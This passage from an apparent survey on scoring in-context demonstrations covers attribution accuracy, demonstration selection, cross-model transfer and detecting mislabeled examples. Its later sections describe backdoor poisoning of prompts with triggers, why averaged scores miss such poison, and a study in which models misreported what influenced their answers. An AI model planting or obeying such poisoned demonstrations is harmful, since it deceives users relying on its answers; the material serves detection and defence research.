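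The finding about later examples is weaker support than it seems, because a method that simply gave later text higher scores would reproduce a recency bias without measuring anything about the demonstrations. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods have their own position biases. In one of its tests, on texts that contained a causal relation, integrated gradients had the strongest overall position bias of the methods compared. Ye and colleagues also found that, in associative recall, integrated gradients was better at finding the decisive demonstration when that demonstration was near the end.

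The pattern also appears outside integrated gradients. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) mixed 10 relevant examples with 40 distractors in 30 random orders and measured the size of the gradient for each. The context near the point of prediction had the strongest effect, both in ordinary language models and in diffusion models, which fill in masked text. Since this is still a gradient measure, a stricter check would move one demonstration through the prompt and compare the change in its integrated-gradients score with the change in the effect of deleting it.

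The evidence so far gives more reason to doubt integrated gradients than to trust it for ranking demonstrations. The negative results cover two kinds of test, ten tasks and several models. Users can check the method on their own prompts with little compute by deleting a few high-scored and low-scored demonstrations.

### When the model already knows the answer

The default rules that Gemma 2 2B followed are one example of a more general problem. A demonstration can get a low score because the model would make the same prediction without it. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.95 for the query "Wonderful cast" with no demonstrations, and 0.97 with review A. A's score is only 0.02. If the labels were the meaningless letters X and Y, A might raise the probability of the right letter from 0.50 to 0.80. A's score would then be 0.30, even though it shows the same thing in both prompts,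 because the model couldn't predict the right letter reliably without it.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* studied this with reference passages instead of demonstrations. Its benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Each question comes with six passages, three from documents used to fine-tune a model and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. The researchers could score the same passages with both the original model and the fine-tuned one, which had learned some of the material.

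They propose four measures. The first, BCS, applies to the original model and is the square root of the product of two ratios: the share of the accuracy gain from the full context that the top-scored passages recover on their own, and the share of that gain lost when those passages are removed. A method therefore scores well only if both ratios are high. For TracLLM, a method that searches long contexts by deleting parts of them, the top passage on Llama 3 8B recovered 50% of the gain and removing it lost 75%, so its BCS was 0.61.

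The second measure, CAC, is the agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. The third, APS, is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC. The fourth, SSP, is the share of passages that a method correctly classifies as material the model had learned or as new material.

| Method | CAC, Llama 3 8B | BCS, Llama 3 8B | CAC, Qwen3 32B | BCS, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
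| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Stable scores are not evidence of accurate ones, because a method can give the same wrong ranking twice. On both models, the method with the most consistent scores, measured by BCS for the single top passage, was poor at finding the passage that mattered. TracLLM was best at finding it but had the lowest consistency or tied for lowest.

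Consistency was low for every method. Two random rankings of six passages would agree at about 0.33 on this measure, so the lowest values, 0.34 to 0.37, are barely better than chance. SSP was also close to chance, with a best result of 0.52 compared with 0.50 for guessing. This is unsurprising, because a single number can't separate known material from irrelevant material.

The BCS and APS results warrant caution. For three of the four methods, every ratio behind the BCS values on Llama 3 8B is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that the accuracy gain they divide up was small or coarsely measured. APS ranked the methods differently from LDS and the log-probability drop, but the researchers computed APS on WMDP-Cyber++ and the other two on different datasets, so some of the disagreement may come from the data.

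More importantly, whether rankings should stay the same after fine-tuning depends on what the scores are for. The researchers say they should, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it once the model has learned the same fact. That is reasonable if the goal is to find evidence for a reader to check. If the goal is to measure what changed the model's answer, as it is with v(S), a passage's score should fall once the model can answer without it, so low consistency is partly a correct result.

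For demonstrations, this is another reason to measure v(none) first. If it is already high, low scores for all the demonstrations mean only that they had little left to add. Replacing the labels with meaningless letters, as *DETAIL* did, can show whether a demonstration carries usable information, but the scores then apply to a different prompt.

### Asking the model

Asking the model what it relied on is much simpler, but its answer also needs testing. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) tested such answers using suggestions that a user adds to a question, not demonstrations. Its removal test counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and rarely gave that answer in four attempts without it. Eleven frontier models were then asked what their answers had relied on. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy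 on influential and non-influential suggestions, was only 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of them reported only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini reported 71%, but it also reported relying on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Fine-tuning on statements corrected by the removal test raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. This gain may not carry over to demonstrations, because training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information.

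## Do the scores help to choose better demonstrations?

In most published tests, high-scoring demonstrations make a better prompt than random ones. The gain ranges from more than 7 percentage points of accuracy in one set of experiments to less than 2 in another, and in a third test the random demonstrations did better.

### Choosing a few from a thousand

The strongest evidence comes from Chang and Jia. For each of five classification tasks, they scored 1,000 labeled examples and kept the top 20, split evenly among the labels. They then drew 50 random prompts of three or four demonstrations from those 20 and measured accuracy on 1,000 new questions. Average accuracy was higher than with prompts drawn from all 1,000 examples, by 7.7 points when they scored examples by conditional accuracy and by 6.3 points when they used datamodels. Both figures are averages over GPT-J 6B and OPT 13B.

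These results are for GPT-J with conditional accuracy. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the task in SciCite is to identify why one scientific paper cites another.

| Task | Average, all 1,000 | Average, top 20 | Standard deviation, all → top 20 | Worst prompt, all → top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 11.2 → 5.9 | 50.8% → 68.2% |
| BoolQ | 61.0% | 65.1% | 3.8 → 1.6 | 49.7% → 61.1% |
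| Subj | 59.8% | 70.5% | 8.3 → 10.4 | 50.1% → 50.2% |
| SciCite | 43.8% | 52.3% | 7.2 → 4.4 | 33.6% → 42.0% |
| AG News | 83.5% | 87.3% | 3.8 → 2.6 | 70.4% → 70.5% |

Chang and Jia call these subsets "stable", which is fair for four of the five tasks. On Subj, accuracy rose by nearly 11 points on average, but it varied more from prompt to prompt than before, and the worst prompt still did no better than guessing.

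Averaging over many prompts worked better than two simpler ways of choosing demonstrations. Pooling the demonstrations from the five best prompts seen during scoring gained only about 3 points over no selection, and choosing demonstrations by their accuracy in one-shot prompts gained about 2.

The scores also measured more than label balance. When Chang and Jia put four negative film reviews and no positive ones in each prompt, GPT-J's accuracy was 51.7% with random reviews and 72.8% with reviews chosen with datamodels. Film reviews chosen on SST-2 also helped on IMDb, a different set of reviews. Choosing them by conditional accuracy raised GPT-J's accuracy on IMDb from 86.5% to 90.5% and OPT 13B's from 79.2% to 83.5%.

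Chang and Jia found little or no correlation between the scores and either length or perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Nguyen and Wong also found essentially none. Choosing demonstrations by length or perplexity is therefore probably not a substitute for scoring them.

### Longer prompts, smaller gains

Nguyen and Wong tested seven models on nine tasks, with 10 to 52 demonstrations per prompt. Their best-known result is for LLaMA 13B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The model was 16.3 points more accurate when its demonstrations came from the top fifth of the examples by in-context influence than when they came from the bottom fifth.

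That is the largest of the 36 gaps they list for four of the models. The median gap is about 2 points, and in six cases the bottom fifth did better. Three of those six are on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, including one of 8.4 points for OPT 6.7B. WSC had only 104 validation questions and 154 test questions, so its scores and results are both noisier than the others.

A gap between top and bottom also overstates what selection gains, because nobody would choose the bottom fifth on purpose. On OpenBookQA, LLaMA 13B got 42.7% with the highest-scored demonstrations and 35.7% with random ones, a gain of 7.0 points. Averaging the full results over all 63 combinations of model and task gives much smaller gains:

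| How the demonstrations were chosen | Average gain over random |
|---|---|
| In-context influence | 1.6 points |
| Datamodels | 1.5 points |
| Best prompt seen during scoring | 1.1 points |
| Similarity to the validation questions | 0.5 points |
| One-shot accuracy | 0.2 points |

Selecting demonstrations by in-context influence beat random selection in 49 of the 63 combinations, tied in 3 and lost in 11. The effect is real, but keeping the best prompt from the scoring runs gives two-thirds of the gain without scoring individual demonstrations.

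Several differences could explain why Chang and Jia's gains were so much larger. Their prompts contained four demonstrations, while Nguyen and Wong's contained 40, and good and bad demonstrations partly cancel out in a longer prompt. Chang and Jia also chose from 1,000 candidates instead of 400, and each candidate appeared in at least 120 prompts, compared with about 30 for Nguyen and Wong. Some of Nguyen and Wong's tasks left little room for improvement. On PIQA, for instance, LLaMA 13B scored between 78.1% and 79.1% however they chose the demonstrations.

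### Do newer scores choose better?

Xie and colleagues compared DemoShapley with three older scores on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks were to detect toxic text, predict whether a person has a high income, and name the emotion in a message. Averaged over the six combinations, adding the highest-scored demonstrations gave these accuracies:

| Score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Beta-DemoShapley | 69.2% |
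| DemoShapley | 69.0% |
| Conditional accuracy | 66.8% |
| In-context influence | 65.7% |
| Leave-one-out | 61.8% |

Leave-one-out clearly does worse than DemoShapley. DemoShapley's lead of about 2 points over conditional accuracy is harder to judge because the table has no error estimates. Conditional accuracy and in-context influence should rank demonstrations almost identically and therefore choose nearly the same ones, so the difference between their results gives a rough idea of the noise. That difference was 4.0 points in one case and 1.7 on average, which is not much smaller than DemoShapley's lead.

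Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-J 6B with demonstrations from one dataset and queries from another. In one test, the demonstrations came from BoolQ and the queries from BoolQ Contrast, which consists of BoolQ questions with small edits that usually change the answer. In the other test, the demonstrations were film reviews and the queries were sentences from financial news.

| Accuracy | BoolQ Contrast, 16 demonstrations | BoolQ Contrast, 32 | Financial news, 16 | Financial news, 32 |
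|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 56.8% | 58.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 57.4% | 57.9% | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Conditional accuracy | 55.4% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| In-context influence | 55.6% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| Leave-one-out | 53.5% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Random | 56.2% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 56.8% |

On financial news, every score beat random selection, and DemoShapley did so by more than 10 points. On BoolQ Contrast with 16 demonstrations, random selection beat the three older scores and was less than a point behind DemoShapley.

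Selection can also change how a model treats different groups. On the income task, Xie and colleagues measured the difference between the shares of men and women that GPT-3.5 labeled as high earners. With 16 demonstrations in which both sexes had high incomes equally often, the difference was 0.03 for DemoShapley, 0.06 for conditional accuracy and 0.14 for leave-one-out. When the demonstrations showed high incomes for only one sex, the difference was between 0.11 and 0.17 for every score, so a good scoring method doesn't make up for a biased set of examples.

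*DETAIL* tested curation, which means removing demonstrations from an existing prompt instead of choosing them from a large pool. In the experiment that included integrated gradients and LIME, the researchers removed the ten lowest-scored demonstrations from 20-demonstration prompts for Vicuna 7B. They tested four other methods in the same way. The surrogate classifier in the table is a 2024 method by Vinay M. S., Minh-Hao Van and Xintao Wu. It trains a classifier on a small language model's embeddings of the demonstrations and computes each demonstration's influence on that classifier.

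| Accuracy after removing ten | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETAIL | 74.7% | 60.7% | 55.5% | 41.2% |
| In-context influence | 58.3% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 39.2% |
| Datamodels | 65.8% | 47.7% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Surrogate classifier | 55.6% | 49.3% | 49.8% | 36.1% |
| Text similarity | 67.1% | 46.0% | 43.5% | 35.5% |
| Random removal | 65.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% | 37.9% |

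DETAIL beat random removal by 9 points on average. The comparison with in-context influence and datamodels is less informative, because the researchers ran both on few, short prompts. They computed in-context influence from 100 prompts with one demonstration each, although Nguyen and Wong found that their scores help most with eight or more demonstrations. They fitted the datamodels to ten prompts of four, so each demonstration appeared only about twice, whereas Chang and Jia's methods need about 40 appearances. The table does show that DETAIL is a good choice when there are only a few seconds for scoring.

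The surrogate classifier took about as long as DETAIL (7 to 11 seconds, compared with 5 to 10), so the comparison between those two is fairer. Both compute influence on a small stand-in model, but DETAIL's stand-in uses hidden states from the model that will answer the queries, which may be why DETAIL did better.

In the main curation experiment, *DETAIL* deliberately gave five of the 20 demonstrations wrong labels. The comparison probably used the same setup, so much of DETAIL's gain could come from finding those five, which is easier than choosing among correctly labeled demonstrations.

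### When random demonstrations won

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that choosing by average accuracy made prompts worse than choosing at random. They used Llama 2 13B and QNLI, a task about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The selection had four steps:

1. Draw 20 random examples and add them to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy after each addition. Do this in 20 random orders.
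2. Repeat with four more sets of 20 examples.
3. Average the accuracies associated with each example, and express the result as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of its own set.
4. Take the six examples with the highest scores and the six with the lowest.

Prompts made from the six highest-scoring demonstrations were always more accurate than the instruction alone, and their accuracy hardly changed with the order or number of demonstrations. Random demonstrations gave much more variable results, but they were more accurate on average than the top six whenever the prompt had more than one demonstration. Prompts made from the six lowest-scoring demonstrations stayed about as accurate as the instruction alone.

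One possible cause is noise in the scores. Each example appeared only with the same 19 others, and one that happened to be added late was measured mostly in longer prompts, which tend to give more accurate predictions. But noise alone should make the top six perform about as well as random examples, not worse. It also wouldn't explain why the top and bottom groups were both unusually steady.

A lack of diversity, especially in the labels, could explain more. Schoch and Ji ranked all the examples together, without reserving places for each label. If the scores partly reflected the label, the top six could mostly have one label and the bottom six the other. Each group would then push the model toward one answer, whatever the order of its examples, so the results would be steady but not very accurate. A random draw would usually include both labels. Repeating the test with three examples of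 each label would show whether this is right.

Similar wording is a less likely cause. Chang and Jia found that their successful subsets were no more diverse than random subsets, either in the words used or in sentence embeddings. They did balance the labels, though, which fits the explanation above.

The top six may also have worked badly together. They came from different sets of 20, so Schoch and Ji had no evidence about the combination until they tested it.

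The result covers only one model and one dataset, although the rest of the paper uses eight of each. A single loss to random selection isn't surprising, since Nguyen and Wong's method lost in 11 of 63 combinations. Schoch and Ji ask whether there is a general tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Chang and Jia's results suggest there isn't, because GPT-J's average accuracy rose on four of their five tasks while the variation between prompts fell.

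### The best demonstrations may not make the best prompt

Ranking demonstrations and taking the top few assumes that their effects add up. The film reviews show how this can go wrong. Suppose that the pool also contains a fourth review, D, which reads "The actors are superb → Positive" and raises v by 0.10 in any prompt. For prompts of two demonstrations, the scores are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
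| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| In-context influence | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.03 |

Both methods choose A and B. But these two are near copies, so together they give v = 0.80, the same as A alone. A and D give 0.90. The scores are correct averages, and B is more useful than D in a typical prompt, but B isn't useful in a prompt that already contains A.

Something like this may have happened in Nguyen and Wong's results for LLaMA 7B on BoolQ. Random prompts from the top fifth of examples beat those from the bottom fifth by 4.3 points, so the scores contained some information. Yet the prompt made from the highest-scored examples got 72.7%, compared with 80.3% for random examples. Poor scores could also have contributed, but the result shows that a ranking can be right on the whole while its top examples make a bad prompt. Xie and colleagues also found that adding too many demonstrations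 sometimes lowered accuracy, even when all of them had positive values.

One remedy is to choose the demonstrations one at a time and measure the remaining candidates again after each choice. Once A is chosen, B adds nothing and D adds 0.10, so this greedy method picks D next. But choosing 52 demonstrations from 400 this way takes about 19,500 prompts, whereas Nguyen and Wong needed only about 231 to score every candidate. The greedy method can also miss demonstrations that help only in combination, like the two arithmetic examples.

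A remedy that needs less computation is to discard the candidates with low scores, build several prompts from the rest, and test each prompt as a whole. Chang and Jia do something similar, drawing random prompts from the top 20 candidates instead of always using the top four. Adding a final test of each prompt would also catch bad combinations.

### Other ways to choose

The usual alternative is to choose demonstrations by their similarity to the query. This has an advantage over all the task-level scores because each query gets its own demonstrations. Nguyen and Wong's comparison doesn't test this advantage properly, because they chose one fixed set of examples close to the validation questions and used it for every test question.

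In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrieved demonstrations for each query using BM25, a standard measure of word overlap. On Llama 3 8B, the average accuracy over five tasks was 74.8% with BM25 and 73.3% with random demonstrations. Most of the gain came from SST-5, where the model rates sentiment on a five-point scale. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 1.3 points lower with BM25 than with random demonstrations.

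Similarity is least useful when the pool mixes examples of several tasks whose inputs look alike. Zhang and colleagues tested their gradient-estimation method on an artificial case of this, using a pool of 3,000 points from three linear functions and queries from only one of them. If the inputs follow the same distribution for every function, comparing them doesn't help, because only the labels depend on the function. Scores based on estimated loss do use the labels, and the method picked out examples of the right function. Predictions made with these examples had lower error than those made with examples chosen by similarity or at random.

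In a real pool of mixed tasks, the wording would often reveal the task, so choosing demonstrations by similarity should work better than it did here. On six datasets of sentiment classification and mathematical reasoning, Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 11% over the strongest alternative, which first finds similar examples and then chooses among them by the model's loss. They also report using 49% less computation.

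Another approach is to score whole sets of demonstrations instead of individual ones. Wang and colleagues train small models to predict whether a given query will succeed with a given set:

1. Run the language model on each training query with several random sets of demonstrations, and record which answers are right.
2. Use the success rates to sort the queries into four levels of difficulty.
3. Train one model to predict a new query's level, and others to predict whether a particular set will work for it.
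4. For a new query, draw random sets until the predictor accepts one, or until a limit that depends on the level.

Random draws are enough because a good set is often easy to find. If a fraction ρ of random sets leads to the right answer, the chance that at least one of K sets does is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ. With ρ = 0.3, five draws give an 83% chance. With ρ = 0.05, 20 draws give only a 64% chance, so the hardest queries get one random set and a warning tag.

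This method averaged 77.6% on Llama 3 8B, 4.3 points above random demonstrations and 2.8 above BM25. It can also learn that A and B are a poor pair, since it evaluates them together. But it gives no score to A or B alone, so it can improve the answers without showing which demonstration was responsible.

*Similar Is Not Useful* also provides some evidence from robot control, where the five highest-scored demonstrations led to success far more often than the five lowest-scored. This shows that the approach can work when the demonstrations are recorded robot movements instead of labeled text, but it doesn't measure the gain over choosing demonstrations at random.

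### Do the scores transfer to another model?

Scoring demonstrations on a small open model and using the scores on a larger or closed one would save a lot of computation, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

Chang and Jia found that the correlation between GPT-J's and OPT 13B's scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.46 across the five tasks. The two models shared between one and four of their top 20 examples, while two random sets of 20 from 1,000 would share 0.4 on average. Agreement was better between OPT 6.7B and OPT 13B, with correlations of 0.76 on SST-2 and 0.42 on AG News. Nguyen and Wong also found more agreement within model families. On each task, all seven of their models had at most four top or bottom examples in common.

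Noise in the scores probably accounts for some of this disagreement. Examples that score highly for more than one model may be especially good. Four SST-2 reviews were in the top 20 for both GPT-J and OPT 13B, and a prompt made of these four averaged 87% to 90% on three models over all 24 orders. GPT-J and OPT 13B both did worse with prompts drawn from their own top 20. The third model, OPT 6.7B, had only one of the four in its top 20.

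*DETAIL* reports the most impressive transfer between models. The researchers used scores from Vicuna 7B to remove ten of 20 demonstrations, then gave the shortened prompts to GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 accuracy | Ten removed by DETAIL | Ten removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Subj | 84.2% | 66.0% |
| SST-2 | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| AG News | 51.5% | 44.7% |

The average gain is 17.9 points, about twice the gain on Vicuna itself. Each trial had only 20 test questions, but with 20 trials per dataset, most of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

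Wrong labels are the most likely reason that scores transfer this well even though models rarely agree on the best examples. A wrong label is likely to hurt almost any model when the labels are meaningless letters, as they were here. If the prompts included wrong labels, as in the paper's main curation experiment, Vicuna only had to identify demonstrations that would be bad for any model. The reordering results fit this explanation, since using Vicuna's scores to reorder GPT-3.5's prompts gave no clear gain unless some labels were wrong. So it is reasonable to use a small model to screen out bad demonstrations for a larger one, but there is much less reason to trust its ranking of the good ones.

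### The labels used for scoring

A four-shot prompt appears to need only four labeled examples, but choosing those four can use hundreds more.

| | Labeled candidates | Labeled validation questions | Demonstrations in the final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Jia | 1,000 | 100–200 | 3–4 |
| Chang and Jia, unlabeled version | 0 | 100–200 | 3–4 |
| Nguyen and Wong | 400 | 200 (104 for WSC) | 10–52 |
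| DETAIL | 20 | 20 | 10 |

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho raised this objection to few-shot research in general. If researchers use many labeled examples to choose a prompt, its accuracy doesn't show what the model can do with only a few. Someone with only four labeled examples couldn't have found that prompt.

The objection also affects the choice of baseline. Chang and Jia note that four chosen demonstrations can beat 16 or 24 random ones on SST-2 and AG News. That helps anyone who wants a short prompt, but the random prompts used at most 24 labels, while choosing the four took more than 1,000. A fairer baseline would use the same labels differently, for example by retrieving similar examples for each query, filling a much longer prompt or training a small classifier. The best prompt seen during scoring is one such baseline,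 and on Nguyen and Wong's tasks it was only half a point behind in-context influence.

The unlabeled version of Chang and Jia's method partly answers the objection. It pairs every unlabeled input with each possible label, scores all the pairs, and keeps the best. It needs labels only for the validation questions, though that still means at least 100 labels to choose a prompt of three or four demonstrations. The chosen demonstrations beat random, correctly labeled ones by 5.7 points on average. Some of the chosen labels were wrong (about half on BoolQ), but correcting the wrong labels lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points on GPT-J and 0.4 on OPT 13B.

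This is not much of a problem for a company that already has the labels and will use the same prompt a million times, because it only has to score the demonstrations once and a shorter prompt saves computation on every query. It is a bigger problem for someone with only 20 labeled examples, since every example set aside for validation is one fewer to put in the prompt.

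## Can the scores find mislabelled or poisoned demonstrations?

Much of DETAIL's advantage in choosing demonstrations probably came from finding wrong labels, so the scores may be more useful for detecting bad examples than for ranking good ones. How well this works depends on how the bad demonstration got into the prompt. An annotator might have made a mistake, or an attacker might have added demonstrations that lower accuracy on every query or that do nothing until a query contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025), a survey of attacks on training data, calls the first kind of attack untargeted and the second a backdoor attack. Unlike poisoned training data, which changes a model's weights, a poisoned demonstration affects only the prompts that contain it.

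### Accidental wrong labels

*DETAIL* tests detection on 100 prompts of 20 demonstrations each, with four demonstrations in each prompt given a wrong label. It checks the demonstrations in order of self-influence, which is high for a demonstration that the others don't support. On both Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B, this finds the wrong labels much faster than leave-one-out, which does little better than checking in random order.

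The test put leave-one-out at a disadvantage because each prompt had only one query. Suppose a negative review has the wrong label "Positive". If the query is also positive, that label can push the model toward the right answer, so the mislabeled review looks helpful. It looks harmful only when the query is negative. Averaging over many queries would cancel much of this effect. Self-influence avoids the problem because it doesn't use the query.

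Xie and colleagues averaged the scores over a set of development questions. They took 100 examples from each of two tasks, detecting toxic text and predicting whether a person has a high income, and flipped 10 labels in each set. The table shows how many of the 10 mislabelled examples were among the 10 and the 20 lowest-scored examples.

| Flipped labels in the bottom 10 / bottom 20 | Toxicity, GPT-3.5 | Toxicity, GPT-J | Income, GPT-3.5 | Income, GPT-J |
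|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 3 / 7 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 6 |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 4 / 6 | 3 / 6 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| Conditional accuracy | 2 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 2 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| In-context influence | 2 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 2 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 4 |
| Expected by chance | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

DemoShapley's result on toxicity is clearly better than chance, since a random ranking would put seven or more of the ten flipped labels in the bottom 20 only about once in 2,500 tries. Its lead over the other scores is much less certain. With GPT-3.5, it found one more flipped label than leave-one-out on toxicity and one fewer than conditional accuracy on income.

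Even with the best result, someone who reads the 20 lowest-scored examples checks 13 correct labels to find seven of the ten wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the examples with flipped labels had an average rank of 22 out of 100, which implies that the three missed ones were somewhere near the middle of the ranking.

Xie and colleagues suggest that DemoShapley found flipped labels more easily on toxicity because those labels contradict what the model learned in training. Calling an insult harmless is plainly wrong, but almost any combination of age, job and education could belong to a high earner. If this is the reason, asking the model to label each text itself and looking for disagreements may be an easier way to find the wrong labels on toxicity, and would be a useful baseline for any detection score.

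All five scores ranked the flipped labels closer to the bottom with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-J on both tasks. This fits the earlier finding that larger models are influenced more by the labels in a prompt, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-J differ in more than size.

Nguyen and Wong also read low-scored demonstrations and found a wrong label on the question about the senses of "tea". This is useful, but showing that low scores help find errors would require reading an equal number of high-scored demonstrations and finding fewer errors.

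Low scores and wrong labels also do not always coincide. In Chang and Jia's experiment with unlabeled data, correcting the wrong labels among the top-scored demonstrations made the prompts slightly worse. Anyone cleaning a dataset should therefore use the scores to choose which demonstrations to review, and check each label before changing it.

### When most of the labels are wrong

As the film-review regression showed, self-influence is useful only if most of the demonstrations have the right labels. Suppose that a prompt contains 20 positive reviews, some mislabeled "Negative", and that the model's hidden states for all 20 are the same. A regression with almost no penalty then predicts the average label for every review. With "Positive" coded as 1 and "Negative" as −1, the squared errors are:

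| Wrong labels out of 20 | Prediction | Squared error, wrong label | Squared error, right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 16 | −0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |

Because the penalty is so small and the hidden states are identical, each review's self-influence in DETAIL is proportional to this squared error. When four labels are wrong, those four reviews get the highest scores. When 16 are wrong, the four correctly labelled reviews get exactly those high scores instead, so a user who deleted the top four would keep only mislabelled reviews.

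A correct label can look wrong if most of the similar examples are mislabelled, even when those examples are a small part of the prompt. Suppose only five reviews in a prompt are sarcastic and an annotator misread three of them. Only 15% of the prompt's labels are wrong, but if the model represents sarcastic reviews differently from the rest, the two correct labels in that group could look like the mistakes.

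Scores that use separate validation questions can avoid this problem if those questions have trustworthy labels. Deleting a wrong demonstration should then raise accuracy even if most of the others are wrong too. DETAIL's score for a demonstration's influence on a query also uses a label from outside the prompt, but its regression is still fitted to demonstrations that are mostly wrong.

### Poison that lowers accuracy

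An attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general can do more damage than random mistakes by choosing which demonstrations to change. In one experiment, *DETAIL* put wrong labels on ten of the 20 demonstrations in film-review prompts for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 27.5% when the ten were picked at random, 14.5% when they were those with the highest influence on the query, and 44.5% when they were those with the lowest. An attacker would usually have less information, because computing these scores requires the query and its correct answer.

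This kind of poison is the easiest to find with task-level scores, because it affects predictions on ordinary validation questions. The main difficulties are those already described, such as near copies hiding each other's effect. Self-influence would be a poor choice because half of the labels are wrong.

An attacker can also leave the labels alone and edit the text. Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, did this with tweets about human metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. They randomly replaced words with synonyms or added "not", and used five labeled tweets in each prompt. To find the altered tweets, they tried spectral filtering, which works like this:

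1. Convert each tweet to an embedding with a small language model.
2. Find the direction in which the embeddings vary most.
3. Discard the roughly 2% of tweets that lie furthest along that direction.

The filter flagged 874 of 50,285 tweets both when the attack had altered a quarter of the tweets and when it had altered all of them. It therefore caught at most 7% of the altered tweets in the first case and 1.7% in the second.

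There is also little evidence that the attack worked. Accuracy was 33.4% before the poisoning and 36.9% after it, and random guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Jhuma and Faisal emphasize that 67% of the predictions changed, but two sets of random guesses would also differ about 67% of the time. They write that a placeholder function simulated the predictions "for demonstration purposes", so these figures may not come from a language model.

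Spectral filtering looks only at the text, so a tweet gets the same score whether its label is right or wrong. A 2% cutoff also doesn't work for a prompt of 20 demonstrations, because 2% of 20 is less than one demonstration. The filter never measures how a demonstration changes the answer, so it isn't an attribution method. Jhuma and Faisal suggest trying influence functions in future work.

### Poison with a trigger

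In a backdoor attack on a prompt, the attacker adds demonstrations that pair a trigger with a chosen answer, so that the model gives that answer when a query contains the trigger and answers normally otherwise. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang et al., 2025) tested such an attack on GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. With the poisoned demonstrations in the prompt, the model still labeled 90.0% of ordinary film reviews correctly. It gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of the reviews that contained the trigger and should have had the other label.

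Task-level scores are likely to miss this because they average over queries. Suppose that 2 of 200 validation queries contain the trigger. On those two, a poisoned demonstration raises the probability of the attacker's answer by 0.70, and lowers that of the right answer by the same amount. On the other 198 it does nothing. Its average effect on the right answer is

−(2 × 0.70 + 198 × 0)/200 = −0.007.

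If the model's accuracy is 50%, measuring it on 200 queries gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 0.035, which is five times as large.

Using the same 200 queries with and without the demonstration removes much of this error. But even an exact score of −0.007 wouldn't look suspicious, because ordinary demonstrations in Nguyen and Wong's tests scored as low as −0.022.

The sample may also contain fewer than two triggered queries. If 1 query in 1,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including none. In that case, the poisoned demonstration's score depends only on how it affects ordinary queries, and the score could even be positive.

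Self-influence can also miss triggered poison because demonstrations that share a trigger make one another's wrong labels easier to fit. For example, a prompt might contain 16 correctly labeled reviews, half of them positive, and four negative reviews labeled "Positive". If we fit a ridge regression with a penalty of 1 and the review's sentiment, coded as 1 or −1, as the only feature, the squared error on each mislabeled review is 2.47. If all four contain the same trigger, and the hidden states include a second feature that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the regression can use this feature to fit the wrong labels, and the squared error drops to 0.14. A correctly labeled but unusual review could easily have a larger error.

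Per-query attribution is much better suited to this problem, once someone has noticed a suspicious answer. Here v should be the probability of the answer the model gave. Suppose that a prompt has two poisoned demonstrations and the query contains the trigger. The attacker's answer has a probability of 0.20 with neither demonstration, 0.85 with either one, and 0.90 with both. Leave-one-out gives each a score of only 0.05, because the other is still in the prompt. Their Shapley values are 0.35 each, and deleting both lowers the probability by the full 0.70.

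A simple first test is to look for unusual words that the suspicious query shares with some demonstrations, and delete all those demonstrations together. This works only if the trigger is visible in the text. Tang and colleagues found that a writing style can also act as a cue, and a style would be harder to spot.

### Tracing a suspicious answer

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, developed a method for finding the texts in a long prompt that caused a particular output. It returns a fixed number of texts, K, which was five in most of their experiments:

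1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
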